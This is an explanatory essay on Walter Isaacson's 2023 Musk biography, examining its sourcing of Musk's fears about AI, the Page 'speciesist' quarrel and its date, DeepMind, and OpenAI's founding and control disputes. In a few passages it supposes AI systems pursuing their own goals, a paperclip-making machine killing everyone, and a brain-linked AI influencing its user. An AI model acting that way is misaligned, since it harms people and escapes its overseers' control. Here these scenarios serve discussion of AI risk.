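# Walter Isaacson's "Elon Musk" (2023) on Musk's fear of AI and his AI companies

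## How Isaacson wrote the book and how reviewers judged its accuracy

*Elon Musk* is an authorized biography of the businessman who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. Simon & Schuster published it on September 12, 2023, and it debuted at number one on the New York Times nonfiction list. Its author, Walter Isaacson, teaches history at Tulane University. He previously edited TIME magazine, ran CNN and the Aspen Institute, and wrote biographies of Henry Kissinger, Benjamin Franklin, Albert Einstein, Steve Jobs, Leonardo da Vinci and the biochemist Jennifer Doudna. Most of the book is about cars, rockets and Musk's purchase of Twitter. A smaller part covers how Musk came to fear artificial intelligence and what he did about it.

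The biography was authorized in the sense that Musk cooperated, but he did not approve the text. In The Economic Club of Washington, D.C.'s *Walter Isaacson* (2023), a transcript of a public event, Isaacson recalled that a mutual friend, the investor Antonio Gracias, had arranged a phone call between the two men that lasted an hour and a half. Isaacson asked to spend one week a month with Musk for two years, with access to every meeting. He said Musk would have no control over the book and could not read it in advance. Musk agreed and announced the biography on Twitter before Isaacson had told his own publisher. Isaacson said Musk kept the agreement except for highly classified discussions, such as those with General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

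### The AI story and who vouches for it

The book is chronological, so its AI episodes are scattered through it, but *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023), published in TIME, joins them into a single story. It begins in 2012, when Musk met Demis Hassabis, a video-game designer and AI researcher who had co-founded DeepMind. Hassabis warned him that machines might one day surpass humans and dispose of them, and Musk invested $5 million in DeepMind to keep an eye on it. Musk argued about the danger with his friend Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, and failed to stop Google from buying DeepMind in January 2014. In 2015 Musk and the entrepreneur Sam Altman, who now heads OpenAI, founded it as a nonprofit laboratory to counter Google. Musk broke with OpenAI in 2018, after its team refused to fold it into Tesla, and started his own AI company, xAI, in 2023. The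 xAI episode was almost too late for the book. Isaacson told GeekWire that he was finishing the manuscript when Musk got in touch to say there was another chapter.

Superintelligence, which Hassabis was warning Musk about, is machine intelligence that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do the full range of intellectual tasks humans can. In the book, Musk also requires AGI to be able to act in the physical world, such as in a factory or on Mars. This requirement favors Tesla, which builds self-driving software and a humanoid robot and had no chatbot in 2023.

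The reliability of a statement in the AI chapters depends on its source, which Isaacson doesn't always make clear. For the xAI episode, the source is Isaacson himself. In March 2023 Musk summoned him to the Austin house of Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's brain-implant company Neuralink, and told him on her patio about the plan for an AI company. Isaacson describes the couple's twins on their laps, the coffee that Zilis microwaved so that Musk wouldn't gulp it, and Musk's long silences. His account is about as good as biographical evidence gets for what Musk said that day, though it can't show that what Musk said was true. Musk had them leave their phones in the house and only later agreed that Isaacson could use what he had said about AI, so he seems to have had some control over the use of this one conversation.

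Isaacson describes the quarrel with Page just as vividly, though he did not witness it. He sets it at Musk's birthday party in Napa Valley in 2013 (other accounts give a different year), long before he began his research. Page asks why it would matter if machines overtook humans and calls Musk a "specist," someone biased toward his own species. Musk answers that he is pro-human. Isaacson's TIME adaptation cites no witness to the exchange and paraphrases most of the argument on both sides. The only full sentences it quotes are Musk's closing reply, and it quotes a single word from Page, which suggests that the story came from Musk, years afterward. Elsewhere Isaacson attributes claims more clearly. He quotes Musk saying "Obama got it" about a meeting in May 2015 at which Musk urged the president to regulate AI, so the reader can see that Obama's side is missing.

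Isaacson quotes Hassabis as saying that he and Musk "hit it off right away" and that he went to see the rocket factory, which gives the opening scene a second witness. But Isaacson narrates the warning about AI, and the silence of almost a minute before Musk accepted it, in his own words, and either Hassabis or Musk could be the source. Altman's best-known line in the story, that Musk is "a jerk" who nonetheless "does really care" about humanity's future, comes from an interview with the journalist Kara Swisher, as Isaacson acknowledges. The line is valuable because it didn't come from Musk, but it is an opinion of his character and doesn't establish what happened at OpenAI.

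### The Starlink correction

Before the book went on sale, a passage about the war in Ukraine drew news coverage of how Isaacson turned Musk's words into scenes. Ukraine's army had relied on Starlink, SpaceX's network of internet satellites, after Russia invaded in 2022. Isaacson told The Economic Club of Washington, D.C., that Musk called him one Friday night that September, while he was at a football game at his old high school in New Orleans. Musk said that the Ukrainians were using Starlink for a sneak attack on the Russian fleet in Crimea and that he was not going to allow it.

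In the book, Isaacson turned this call into a scene in which Musk gives an order. In the passage, which Elizabeth Lopatto quotes in The Verge's *How the Elon Musk biography exposes Walter Isaacson* (2023), Musk "secretly told his engineers to turn off coverage" within 100 km of the Crimean coast, so that the Ukrainian drone submarines "lost connectivity and washed ashore harmlessly." CNN reported the claim and the Washington Post ran an excerpt on September 7, 2023.

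Musk replied late the same day that SpaceX "did not deactivate anything." He wrote that government authorities, whom he didn't identify, had made an emergency request to activate Starlink all the way to Sevastopol, and that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Fortune (2023) pointed out that declining to activate coverage, as opposed to deactivating it, suggests that Kyiv was the side trying to change the rules.

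Isaacson began to back away from his account that Friday, when he posted that the Ukrainians had wrongly believed that coverage reached Crimea and had asked Musk to enable it for the attack. Musk refused, he wrote, because he thought, "probably correctly," that the attack would cause a major war. (Soon afterward, Isaacson told GeekWire that this fear was maybe "too apocalyptic.") In a second post, Isaacson wrote that, based on his conversations with Musk, he had "mistakenly thought" that Musk first decided this policy on the night of the attack. Musk "now says" that the policy was older and that he merely reaffirmed it that night. Musk thanked him for the correction, according to Computing's *Musk 'switched off Starlink in Ukraine over nuclear fears'*.

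The Washington Post then corrected its excerpt. In a note quoted in a report by CNN's Oliver Darcy, carried by ABC 17 News, the Post wrote that Isaacson had learned that his book "mischaracterized the attempted attack by Ukrainian drones." The Post now wrote that Musk "had already disabled ('geofenced') coverage" within 100 km of the coast before the attack began, and that when the Ukrainians discovered this, they asked him to activate coverage there and he refused. Simon & Schuster promised to update future editions.

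These accounts don't fully agree, because Musk said that SpaceX had deactivated nothing, while the Post's wording implies that he had disabled coverage at some earlier date. The Ukrainian general Kyrylo Budanov confirmed that Starlink had not worked near Crimea for a time, but that doesn't establish who had switched off what, or when.

Isaacson explained the mistake to GeekWire: "I made an interpretation." Musk had told him that he would not allow Starlink to be used, and Isaacson himself added the claim that it was switched off. So Musk doesn't seem to have misled him on this point. But no independent witness confirmed the account before it was printed. Lopatto, in The Verge, went through the chapter's notes and found interviews with Musk and two of his close associates, some emails, text messages from the Ukrainian minister Mykhailo Fedorov that Musk himself had provided, and press articles,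 none of which supported the detail of submarines washing ashore. Isaacson listed no interview with a Ukrainian or American officer. When Musk objected, Isaacson replaced his account with another that also rested on Musk's word.

The journalism professor Dan Kennedy, in *Isaacson's screw-up over Crimea will hurt his book*, thought the affair was a very big deal for Isaacson and would limit the damage to Musk. Musk caught the Crimea error within hours because it made him look bad, but he has no such reason to check the Napa Valley scene in the AI chapters for mistakes, since it makes him look good.

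### What the reviewers thought

Constance Grady of Vox was among the kindest reviewers of Isaacson's reporting, which she called "rigorous and dogged" in the extracts collected in Book Marks' *Elon Musk*. She faulted him for what he chose not to examine, and her headline included the phrase "all the wrong questions." Lopatto was harsher and had checked more of his reporting. Near the start of the book, Isaacson describes a wilderness camp from Musk's boyhood where "every few years, one of the kids would die." Lopatto searched the notes for a schoolmate or news article to support this and found neither, so the source was probably the Musk family.

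Other critics blamed Isaacson's access to Musk. Will Oremus of the Washington Post worried that Isaacson's heavy reliance on Musk as a primary source had kept him too close to his subject (quoted in Longreads' *The Journalist and the Billionaire*, 2023). Jennifer Szalai made the point more gently in the New York Times, calling Isaacson a "patient chronicler of obsession" who can seem "too patient" with Musk.

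In her New Yorker review, *How Elon Musk Went from Superhero to Supervillain*, Jill Lepore notes that Isaacson interviewed dozens of people, but that they tended to be chief executives, vice presidents and founders. Isaacson, she adds, is a former chief executive himself and has an affinity for that world. She also finds him nearly silent about apartheid when he describes Musk's childhood in South Africa. Isaacson applies the word "quirky" to the politics of a grandfather of Musk's who published a tract blaming both world wars on Jewish financiers. Another of Lepore's criticisms is relevant to Musk's views on AI. Musk tells Isaacson that Douglas Adams's comic novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* taught him that humanity must extend the scope of consciousness. Lepore reads the novel as, among other things, a satire on imperialism and the very rich, and she faults Isaacson for not challenging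 Musk's reading. Isaacson ends his TIME adaptation by comparing xAI's mission to the giant computer in the same novel.

Brian Merchant, in the Los Angeles Times, blamed the "great man" biography as a form, in which the author may report any amount of cruelty so long as he takes the subject's greatness for granted. He called the Musks "persistent fabulists" and Isaacson's truth "above all, selective." The novelist Gary Shteyngart, in the Guardian, found the book "dull, insight-free." He mostly criticized Isaacson's prose and judgment of people (he objected to the word "knowledgeable" for the podcaster Joe Rogan), so his review has little to do with the book's accuracy.

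Casey Newton, who had covered Twitter closely himself, wrote in Platformer's *Nine wild details from the new Elon Musk biography* that Isaacson's view of the company before the takeover "skews much closer to Musk's" than his own. But Isaacson's access also produced a story that was new to Newton and unflattering to Musk. Isaacson reports that after staff warned that impostors would buy Twitter's new paid verification badges, Musk delayed the launch by two days, told his managers to expect "a massive attack," and went ahead anyway. Newton had assumed that Musk simply didn't believe the warnings.

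Isaacson defends his method by saying that he reports and leaves the judging to others. He told GeekWire that he wasn't trying to preach, and he told The Economic Club of Washington, D.C. that a biographer's only client is the reader and that a biographer has to stop wondering how the subject will feel. He can point to Kissinger, who stopped speaking to him for a while after Isaacson's biography of him. According to The Drift, however, Christopher Hitchens thought that book grossly euphemistic about Kissinger's war crimes. On Starlink, Isaacson maintained that the correction did not change his main point, which was that one private citizen had the power that night to make an attack fail. When Margaret Hoover pressed him in PBS's *Walter Isaacson* (2023) on why Musk attacks censorship in America and not in China, he cited Musk's admission that he has business interests there and said, "So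 I report that."

This approach works well enough for the patio in Austin but badly for Napa Valley, where a reader can't tell whose account he is reading. It also means Isaacson doesn't have to evaluate Musk's ideas. In Gizmodo's *"He Has His Apocalyptic Moods" Walter Isaacson on Elon Musk*, Dan Ackerman asked Isaacson whether Musk had convinced him that AI poses an existential threat. Isaacson talked about Musk rather than AI, saying that Musk has apocalyptic moods and that they "don't last all 24 hours of the day."

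None of these verdicts is based on a check of the AI chapters. Quartz's *Biographer Walter Isaacson offers a revealing but not that surprising portrait* says that Isaacson "deftly handles" AI along with electric vehicles and rockets, but the extract reprinted on Book Marks says nothing more about AI. Lopatto's criticism in The Verge was almost as brief. She wrote that Isaacson had swallowed Musk's hype about AI and the Tesla robot "wholesale," but her evidence was Musk's record of broken promises about batteries and factories.

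She still has a point. In the TIME adaptation, Isaacson writes that Musk's engineers "were actually ahead of OpenAI" in creating AGI. He doesn't attribute the claim to Musk, though it depends on Musk's own definition of AGI. A week after publication, he told the Economic Club that Musk "correctly" regarded chatbots as "mainly a parlor trick" compared with cars and robots. In the same answer he said Tesla collected eight billion frames of video a day, while the figure in his article is 160 billion, though he may have misspoken. Reviewers in September 2023 had little evidence against which to check the book's account of 2012 to 2018, since the emails among OpenAI's founders came out only after Musk sued the company in 2024.

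## DeepMind and the quarrel with Larry Page, 2012–2015

Demis Hassabis was looking for money when he met Musk in 2012. He and two colleagues had started DeepMind in 2010 to build AGI, when few people were interested in AI. Their first big backer was Peter Thiel, an early Facebook investor who had worked with Musk at PayPal. According to *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times article by Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), Hassabis knew that Thiel loved chess and spent a year preparing to meet him. Thiel and his firm invested £1.4 million. About two years later, Hassabis met Musk at a conference that Thiel's investment fund had organized, and got himself a tour of the SpaceX factory.

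In the canteen, Musk explained that a colony on Mars might preserve human consciousness if a war, an asteroid or the collapse of civilization ended life on Earth. In Isaacson's account, Hassabis replied that AI belonged on the list of threats. The Times reports that he said the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow the colonists and destroy them there too. Musk falls silent in both versions, but the Times version explains his silence better. Another danger on Earth would only have been one more reason to leave, whereas a danger that could reach Mars undermined the plan. Neither Isaacson nor the Times makes clear whose memory the account is based on.

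Musk's $5 million stake broke his informal rule against investing in companies he didn't run. Within weeks he had described DeepMind to Larry Page, at whose house in Palo Alto he often stayed. *Book review*, a LessWrong post on Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, says that Musk bragged about the investment and may have helped prompt Google to buy the company. Musk later tried to prevent that purchase.

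### What Page and Musk disagreed about

Isaacson next describes the quarrel at the Napa Valley party. The fullest eyewitness account is in Max Tegmark's earlier book, *Life 3.0* (2017), which describes a long debate after cocktails, with a growing circle of bystanders. Tegmark is an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technology. He was closer to Musk's side, and at the institute's conference that January, Musk had pledged to fund AI safety research. Even so, Tegmark treats Page's views more fairly than Isaacson does.

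In Tegmark's account, Page held that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Page thought the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free rather than trying to stop or enslave them. He also thought that life could spread through the galaxy only in digital form, and worried that paranoia about AI would delay this future or lead to a military takeover of the technology. Musk kept asking why Page was so confident that digital life wouldn't destroy everything people care about. At times Page called Musk a "specieist," which Tegmark explains as someone who treats some life forms as inferior just because they are made of silicon rather than carbon.

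The word "speciesism" comes from the animal rights movement. The British psychologist Richard Ryder coined it in 1970, on the model of "racism", and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). Singer argued that any being that can suffer has a claim to moral consideration, whatever its species. The charge of speciesism has force in the case of a pig because hardly anyone doubts that pigs can suffer, but whether a computer program can suffer is in dispute.

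In the TIME adaptation, Page argues that if a machine could replicate consciousness, the machine's consciousness would be just as valuable as a person's. That may be right, but it doesn't follow that machines may replace people, just as the equal worth of two families doesn't entitle one to the other's house. Page also needs the premise that only the amount of consciousness in the universe matters, not whose it is or what happens to the people replaced. In the guests' account in the Times, Page said that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and the best would win. This is a prediction, and it could justify replacing people only if "best" meant more than "most likely to win."

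Musk's reply mixes two arguments. The first is that human consciousness is a rare flicker of light that nobody should let go out. This counts against Page only if the machines would not be conscious, since conscious machines would keep consciousness alive. The second, "I am pro-human," is a statement of loyalty that doesn't depend on consciousness. Page was insulting this loyalty. A defender of Musk could say that people favor their own children without thinking other children inferior, and that loyalty to one's species is no worse. A critic would answer that racists also appeal to loyalty.

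So a good deal depends on whether the successors would be conscious. Tegmark discussed the question with Page over dinner that evening, and Page called it a red herring. It probably is one for judging whether AI is dangerous. Tegmark argues later in the chapter that if a driverless car hits you, it makes no difference to you whether the car feels anything. But Page was also claiming that a future without humans could be good, which is hard to defend if the machines that replace them are unconscious, unless he thought intelligence was valuable even without experience.

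*A reflection on the posts I have written*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends Page's position more carefully. Its premises are that future AI systems will quite likely be moral patients, meaning beings whose interests count for their own sake, and that silicon versus carbon is an arbitrary distinction, so anyone who wants to treat AI systems as mere property owes a specific ethical reason beyond their not being human. These premises support giving AI systems rights, but they don't make human extinction acceptable, because humans are moral patients too. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2025) raises a harder problem. If consciousness is central to moral standing, the interests of conscious AI systems might outweigh those of humans, in which case Page's principle would favor AI systems over humans rather than treat them as equals.

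The blogger Scott Alexander discussed the quarrel in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), on Astral Codex Ten. He had thought that an unbridgeable gap in values separated Page from Musk, but found that he could side with either man depending on the future he imagined. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which future is likely. Alexander would side with Page if AI systems resembled cleverer humans, lived peacefully alongside people for a while, and then settled the galaxy, with art, politics and fond memories of their ancestors, but with Musk if an unconscious machine built to make paperclips killed everyone and turned the galaxy into paperclips.

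Alexander doubts that the good future would come by default. Consciousness might accompany only a small subset of useful information processing. In humans it seems closely linked to brain waves, and existing AI systems have nothing like them. A society of AI systems might be closer to a hive mind than to a nation of individuals. Music may be an accident of how human brains work, and a system optimized only for a single goal would lack it. He is most confident in rejecting Page's prediction at the party that humans and AI will merge. Humans have never merged with their swords or laptops, he writes, and in chess, teams of a grandmaster and a computer had an advantage over computers alone for only about ten years. This objection also applies to Musk, who testified in 2026 that his brain-implant company Neuralink pursues AI safety through "AI-human symbiosis."

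Alexander then argues that Page's view would still be objectionable even if AIs were conscious, individual and more advanced than humans. He imagines aliens with these qualities coming to kill all humans and take the Earth's resources, and bets that even Page would want to fight them off. He adds that it would be strange to call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. He argues that the right to life, liberty and property comes before any comparison of worth, and says he would be most willing to accept a successor that didn't take over by force.

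Whether the alien example refutes Page depends on what Page said. In Tegmark's account, Page expected a good outcome and didn't defend killing anyone, but in Musk's he came close to defending it. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* (2026) reports Musk's testimony at the trial of Musk v. Altman, his lawsuit against OpenAI and its leaders. Musk said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said this "would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survives." Musk was under oath, but as a plaintiff he had an interest in showing that Google was dangerous, and he was recalling a conversation more than ten years old. Tegmark published his version about two years after the party. Page's side is secondhand in all these accounts, and he may have been hard to hear that night, since a vocal cord ailment has reduced his voice to a whisper.

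### The date of the party

Isaacson puts the quarrel in 2013. Almost everyone else puts it in 2015.

| Source | Date of the quarrel | Where the date comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | July 18, 2015 | A guest who talked with Page that evening |
| Isaacson | Musk's 2013 birthday party | No witness named |
| Metz and colleagues | July 2015, at Musk's 44th birthday party | Reporters who interviewed two guests |
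| Musk's testimony (2026) | 2015 | Musk, under oath |

*Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports the testimony. The journalist Gary Rivlin also gives the date as the summer of 2015 in *AI Valley* (2025), but he could have taken it from earlier reports. The Times doesn't name its two guests, and one of them might be Tegmark, so the rows of the table may not be fully independent either.

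Isaacson's own book contains evidence against his account. In a passage quoted in Greenspun's *Elon Musk provides inspiration for the damaged* (2023), Musk's wife, Talulah Riley, rents an imitation castle in Tarrytown, New York, for his 42nd birthday in June 2013. The party has a Japanese steampunk theme, and Musk injures his neck wrestling a 350-pound sumo champion. ComingSoon's *Why Does Elon Musk Have a Neck Scar?* also places the party there, based on the book. Musk could have celebrated in both New York and California that year, but none of these accounts mentions a second party. Page was also still praising Musk in public in 2014, when he told the interviewer Charlie Rose that he would rather give his money to Musk than to charity.

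The year is almost certainly 2015. Isaacson could have found the exact day in *Life 3.0*, which had been in print for six years. The wrong date may have come from Musk, if he was Isaacson's source for the story, but Musk gave the right year in court, so the mistake could equally be Isaacson's.

### The bid for DeepMind

The date of the quarrel matters because Isaacson uses the quarrel to explain what Musk did next. He writes that Musk was "therefore dismayed" to hear at the end of 2013 that Google planned to buy DeepMind. Musk and his friend Luke Nosek, another PayPal founder, tried to raise money to stop the sale. During a party in Los Angeles, they shut themselves in an upstairs closet and spent an hour on Skype with Hassabis, arguing against the deal. Musk argued that the future of AI "should not be controlled by Larry." Google announced the purchase in January 2014.

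A quarrel in July 2015 can't have caused any of this, though earlier arguments might have. Isaacson describes late-night talks in Palo Alto in which Musk raised the dangers of AI almost obsessively and Page brushed them off, and Musk told the television host Tucker Carlson much the same in April 2023. Thier (2023), in *How Elon Musk lost a friend over AI*, also quotes Ashlee Vance's 2015 biography, in which Musk fears that Page might naively be working on "some evil AI." So Musk may well have distrusted Page's judgment by the end of 2013. But he didn't hear Page make the argument that Isaacson places before the bid, at least in the form the guests remember, until after he had lost DeepMind to Page.

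Hassabis had his own reasons for choosing Google. He disliked fundraising, and it was doubtful that Musk could raise enough, since Thiel had declined to put in more money by late 2012. According to *Book review*, Hassabis chose Google mainly because it credibly promised computing power. Facebook offered more money, but Metz and colleagues report that Mark Zuckerberg refused the founders' two conditions: a ban on military use of DeepMind's technology and an independent board to oversee any AGI. Google accepted both and paid $650 million according to the Times, or $500 million according to Thier.

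In *The Infinity Machine* (2026), Mallaby is less charitable than Isaacson about Musk's motives. In the passages that *Book review* quotes, Musk tried to buy DeepMind "allegedly to safeguard it for humanity" and was still bitter a year later, not wanting anyone to build AI if he couldn't. He took to calling Hassabis an evil genius, citing Hassabis's past work on a computer game called *Evil Genius*. Mallaby interviewed Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' page on the book, so his account probably reflects how people at DeepMind saw Musk. It is a useful corrective to Isaacson, whose closet scene includes only Musk's line. Musk did have some reason to worry about Google, though. In 2017 DeepMind's founders tried to break away from the company, and stayed after Google raised their pay.

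### The safety board and the talk with Obama

The oversight board met once. Isaacson writes that Page agreed to a "safety council" after the purchase, with Musk as a member, and that Musk came away thinking it was basically bullshit. Isaacson gives no date, but the longer text of the Times article, reposted as ABS News Service's *Ego, Fear and Money* (2023), says the board met on August 14, 2015, four weeks after the party, in a conference room next to Musk's office at SpaceX. Page, his co-founder Sergey Brin and Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt, attended. So did Reid Hoffman, another PayPal veteran, and Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies risks to humanity's survival.

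DeepMind's founders said they were pushing ahead and knew the technology carried serious risks. Mustafa Suleyman, one of the three, then gave a talk called "The Pitchforkers Are Coming." He predicted an explosion of disinformation and warned that people who lost their jobs to AI would blame Google. He thought the company would have to share its wealth through a universal basic income. Musk agreed with him. Schmidt called the worries overblown, and Page said AI would create more jobs than it destroyed. Going by this account, the one meeting of a board set up to oversee AGI was largely about unemployment, which makes Musk's verdict easier to understand.

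Isaacson's next sentence begins "So Musk began hosting his own series of dinner discussions" on AI safety and how to counter Google, and he presents the meeting with President Obama as a further result. But Musk met Obama in May 2015, three months before the board meeting. That disappointing meeting may have hardened Musk's views, but it didn't prompt his visit to the White House. He came away from the visit believing that the danger was "not going to rise to the level" of something the president would act on. Musk had begun campaigning even earlier. In January he had attended the Future of Life Institute's conference in Puerto Rico, which Hassabis helped to organize and which the TIME adaptation leaves out.

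Mallaby presents the board meeting as a betrayal. Hassabis had hoped that the best researchers would work on AGI in a single team, like the Manhattan Project, because a race between laboratories would make everyone less careful. He invited Musk and Hoffman in good faith. They listened to DeepMind's plans and then, in Mallaby's words, "used what they had heard to double-cross him" by backing OpenAI, which opened late that year. The quoted passages don't identify anything in DeepMind's plans that OpenAI used. The timing does look bad for Musk. The Times puts the dinner with Sam Altman and several researchers that led to OpenAI a few weeks after the July party, so Musk was planning a rival at about the time he sat on DeepMind's board. Isaacson, who endorsed Mallaby's book as "deeply reported," doesn't mention Hassabis's anger in his TIME adaptation.

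### Why Page stopped speaking to Musk

Metz and colleagues write that the two men stopped speaking soon after the party, and that Musk later called the insult "the last straw." It can't have been a complete break, since both attended the board meeting in August. Isaacson's book, as quoted by Thier, instead attributes the rift to OpenAI hiring Ilya Sutskever, one of Google's best AI researchers, with a salary of $1.9 million and a large starting bonus. "Larry felt betrayed and was really mad at me for personally recruiting Ilya," Musk told Isaacson, and Page "refused to hang out" with him after that.

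The second explanation is more convincing. The insult gave Musk a grievance, but Musk says Page ended the friendship, and Page had reason to do that over losing Sutskever, not over a name he himself had called Musk. In 2012 Google had paid $44 million at auction to hire Sutskever, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and another of Hinton's graduate students. Musk testified that Page and Brin repeatedly tried to persuade Sutskever to stay. After Sutskever went to OpenAI, Musk said, Page "refused to speak to me ever again," as Dawn reports. This matches what Musk had told Isaacson, though both accounts come from Musk.

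Musk's account of how the quarrel led to OpenAI has changed more. In 2023 he told Carlson that OpenAI existed because he used to stay at Page's house and talk late into the night about AI safety, and came to feel that Page wasn't taking it seriously enough. In court three years later, he said that "the reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'speciesist.'" Placing the party in 2015 makes the newer version at least possible, since the dinner with Altman came only weeks later. But the earlier version is more believable, because by then Musk had tried to buy DeepMind, pledged money for safety research and lobbied the president.

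## The founding of OpenAI and Musk's break with it, 2015–2023

Altman proposed a new AI laboratory to Musk almost eight weeks before the party in Napa Valley. His email of May 25, 2015 is the earliest message in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a LessWrong post that collects the founders' correspondence from the court case and OpenAI's releases. Altman thought nothing was likely to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first." He asked whether Y Combinator, the startup incubator he ran, should start a Manhattan Project for AI. By June 24 he had a plan for a team of seven to ten people, a foundation that would own the technology, and a five-person board, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, that would decide how to use it. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

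So Musk can't have been right when he testified that OpenAI exists because Page insulted him, though the insult may have made him more eager. Isaacson also seems to be wrong about who approached whom. The emails show Altman approaching Musk, but Isaacson's TIME adaptation says that Musk, disappointed by Obama, "then turned to Sam Altman," and that the two men decided on a nonprofit laboratory at a small dinner in Palo Alto.

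Isaacson writes that OpenAI was to make its software open-source, publishing its code for anyone to use and change. Musk told him they wanted "something like a Linux version of AI," referring to a free operating system that no single company controls. Musk gave CNBC a similar reason in 2023, according to Fortune (2023). He said he had asked what the opposite of Google would be and concluded that it would be an open-source nonprofit.

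In private, Musk was less attached to the nonprofit form. Three weeks before the launch in December 2015, he told Altman that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. He was objecting mainly to a plan to pay researchers partly in Y Combinator stock, so this is weak evidence that he wanted a business. He also had the founders announce a $1 billion funding commitment, because he thought $100 million would sound hopeless next to Google's spending. He promised to cover whatever other donors didn't provide, and eventually gave about $38 million, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

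### Would many AI systems be safer than a few?

Isaacson says that the founders discussed at dinner whether a few AI systems controlled by big corporations would be safer than many independent ones. They decided that many would be safer because the systems would keep one another in check. He spends only a few sentences on this, but the emails allow a fuller reconstruction.

The argument for publishing OpenAI's code starts from Altman's premise that somebody will build powerful AI whatever anyone does, so the only question is who has it. If one company gets far ahead, everyone else depends on its good intentions and on its engineers making no serious mistake. Musk thought DeepMind was heading for this, and complained of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy." But if many people have systems of about the same ability, the other systems can restrain any one that does harm. Greg Brockman,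 another OpenAI founder, made this point to a Wired fact-checker in March 2016. Publishing the code is the way to give many people such systems.

The argument depends largely on the systems being about equal. Published code makes people equal only if they also have similar hardware. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI groups, had around 100,000 GPUs, the chips used for training AI, while OpenAI had 600. The argument also assumes that defending is about as easy as attacking. Having many well-behaved systems won't help if one careless user can release something that the others can't contain in time, and each additional user makes such an accident more likely.

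Musk heard an objection of this kind three weeks after the launch. On January 2, 2016, someone whose name is blacked out in the court documents emailed him that open-sourcing AI was no panacea and might increase the danger, and linked to an essay by Scott Alexander. Musk forwarded the email to his co-founders, and Sutskever spelled out the objection. If AI goes from modest to overwhelming ability very quickly (a "hard takeoff"), and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind.

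Sutskever didn't dispute this, and answered that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from the results, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science," although sharing was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

This is hard to reconcile with Isaacson's statement that Musk wanted OpenAI "truly open" so that lots of people could build on its code. Before the launch, Altman had proposed requiring the board's approval to release any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk also approved Brockman's answer to Wired that it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. Musk may have changed his mind later, or given Isaacson a simpler version of what he had believed.

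Sutskever's answer also weakens the original argument. If OpenAI stops publishing once its systems become powerful, the checks and balances disappear just when people need them, and OpenAI becomes one more laboratory with a powerful AI. The public would then have to rely on whoever controlled OpenAI, and the founders fought over that control in 2017.

Openness could also help Google, the company the founders were trying to counter. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher Musk had hired away from OpenAI for Tesla, warned in January 2018 that a laboratory too poor to compete was helping Google "for free" by publishing, since Google could copy any advance and apply it at scale. The founders had accepted a race from the start by setting out to beat Google. In a draft charter of April 2018, OpenAI's leaders worried about a race that left no time for safety precautions, and promised to stop competing with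 any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. They also expected to publish less in future. Musk read the draft and said it sounded fine.

### Neuralink and the human will

Musk also wanted to make AI safe by tying it closely to people. Isaacson explains that AI systems were to extend the will of individuals rather than develop their own goals, and that this became one of the reasons for founding Neuralink, whose chips are meant to connect brains directly to computers. In December 2015, before founding Neuralink, Musk drafted an opening statement for OpenAI about spreading AI widely "as an extension of all individual human wills," and Altman kept most of the phrase.

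This idea addresses a danger that openness does not. A hundred competing AI systems could all have goals that are bad for people, and competition among them would then protect nobody. But a chip only carries signals between a brain and a computer. It doesn't make the computer's goals match its user's, and a system with its own goals might use the connection to influence the user. Even if the idea worked perfectly, it would make the problem of hostile users worse, because an AI that helps everyone do what they want also helps murderers. Musk would then have to hope that the decent majority could restrain them. Isaacson raises none of these problems in the TIME adaptation.

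### The for-profit talks of 2017

While training a program to play the video game Dota 2, OpenAI's researchers learned how much computing power they would need. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that the hardware for AGI might cost up to $10 billion. The next day Brockman reported Musk's view that the nonprofit structure had been right early on but "may not be the right one now." On August 11 the program beat top players in the one-on-one version of the game, and Musk wrote that it was time for OpenAI's next step.

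OpenAI (2024) published a timeline of what followed, with emails and text messages attached. The company is a party to the lawsuit, but the documents support much of what it says. In early September, Brockman told Zilis, Musk's liaison with OpenAI, that Musk had sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning between 50 and 60 percent of the new company. According to OpenAI, Musk also said he would need to be chief executive. On September 13 he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly." He imagined a board of perhaps sixteen people, on which he would have a quarter of the influence. OpenAI's summary quotes the claim to initial control but leaves out "this will change quickly," though it prints the whole email below. Two days after that email, Musk's wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a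 stated social purpose, under the name Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies.

Most of what anyone knows about Musk's reasons for wanting control of OpenAI comes from his opponents. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) reports that he wanted $80 billion for a self-sustaining city on Mars, and that he insisted on full control because he had been burned in the past by not having it. Sutskever and Brockman wrote in an email at the time that Musk had told them he needed to be chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he hated the job. Altman testified that when the others asked what would happen to Musk's control after his death, Musk said perhaps it should pass to his children.

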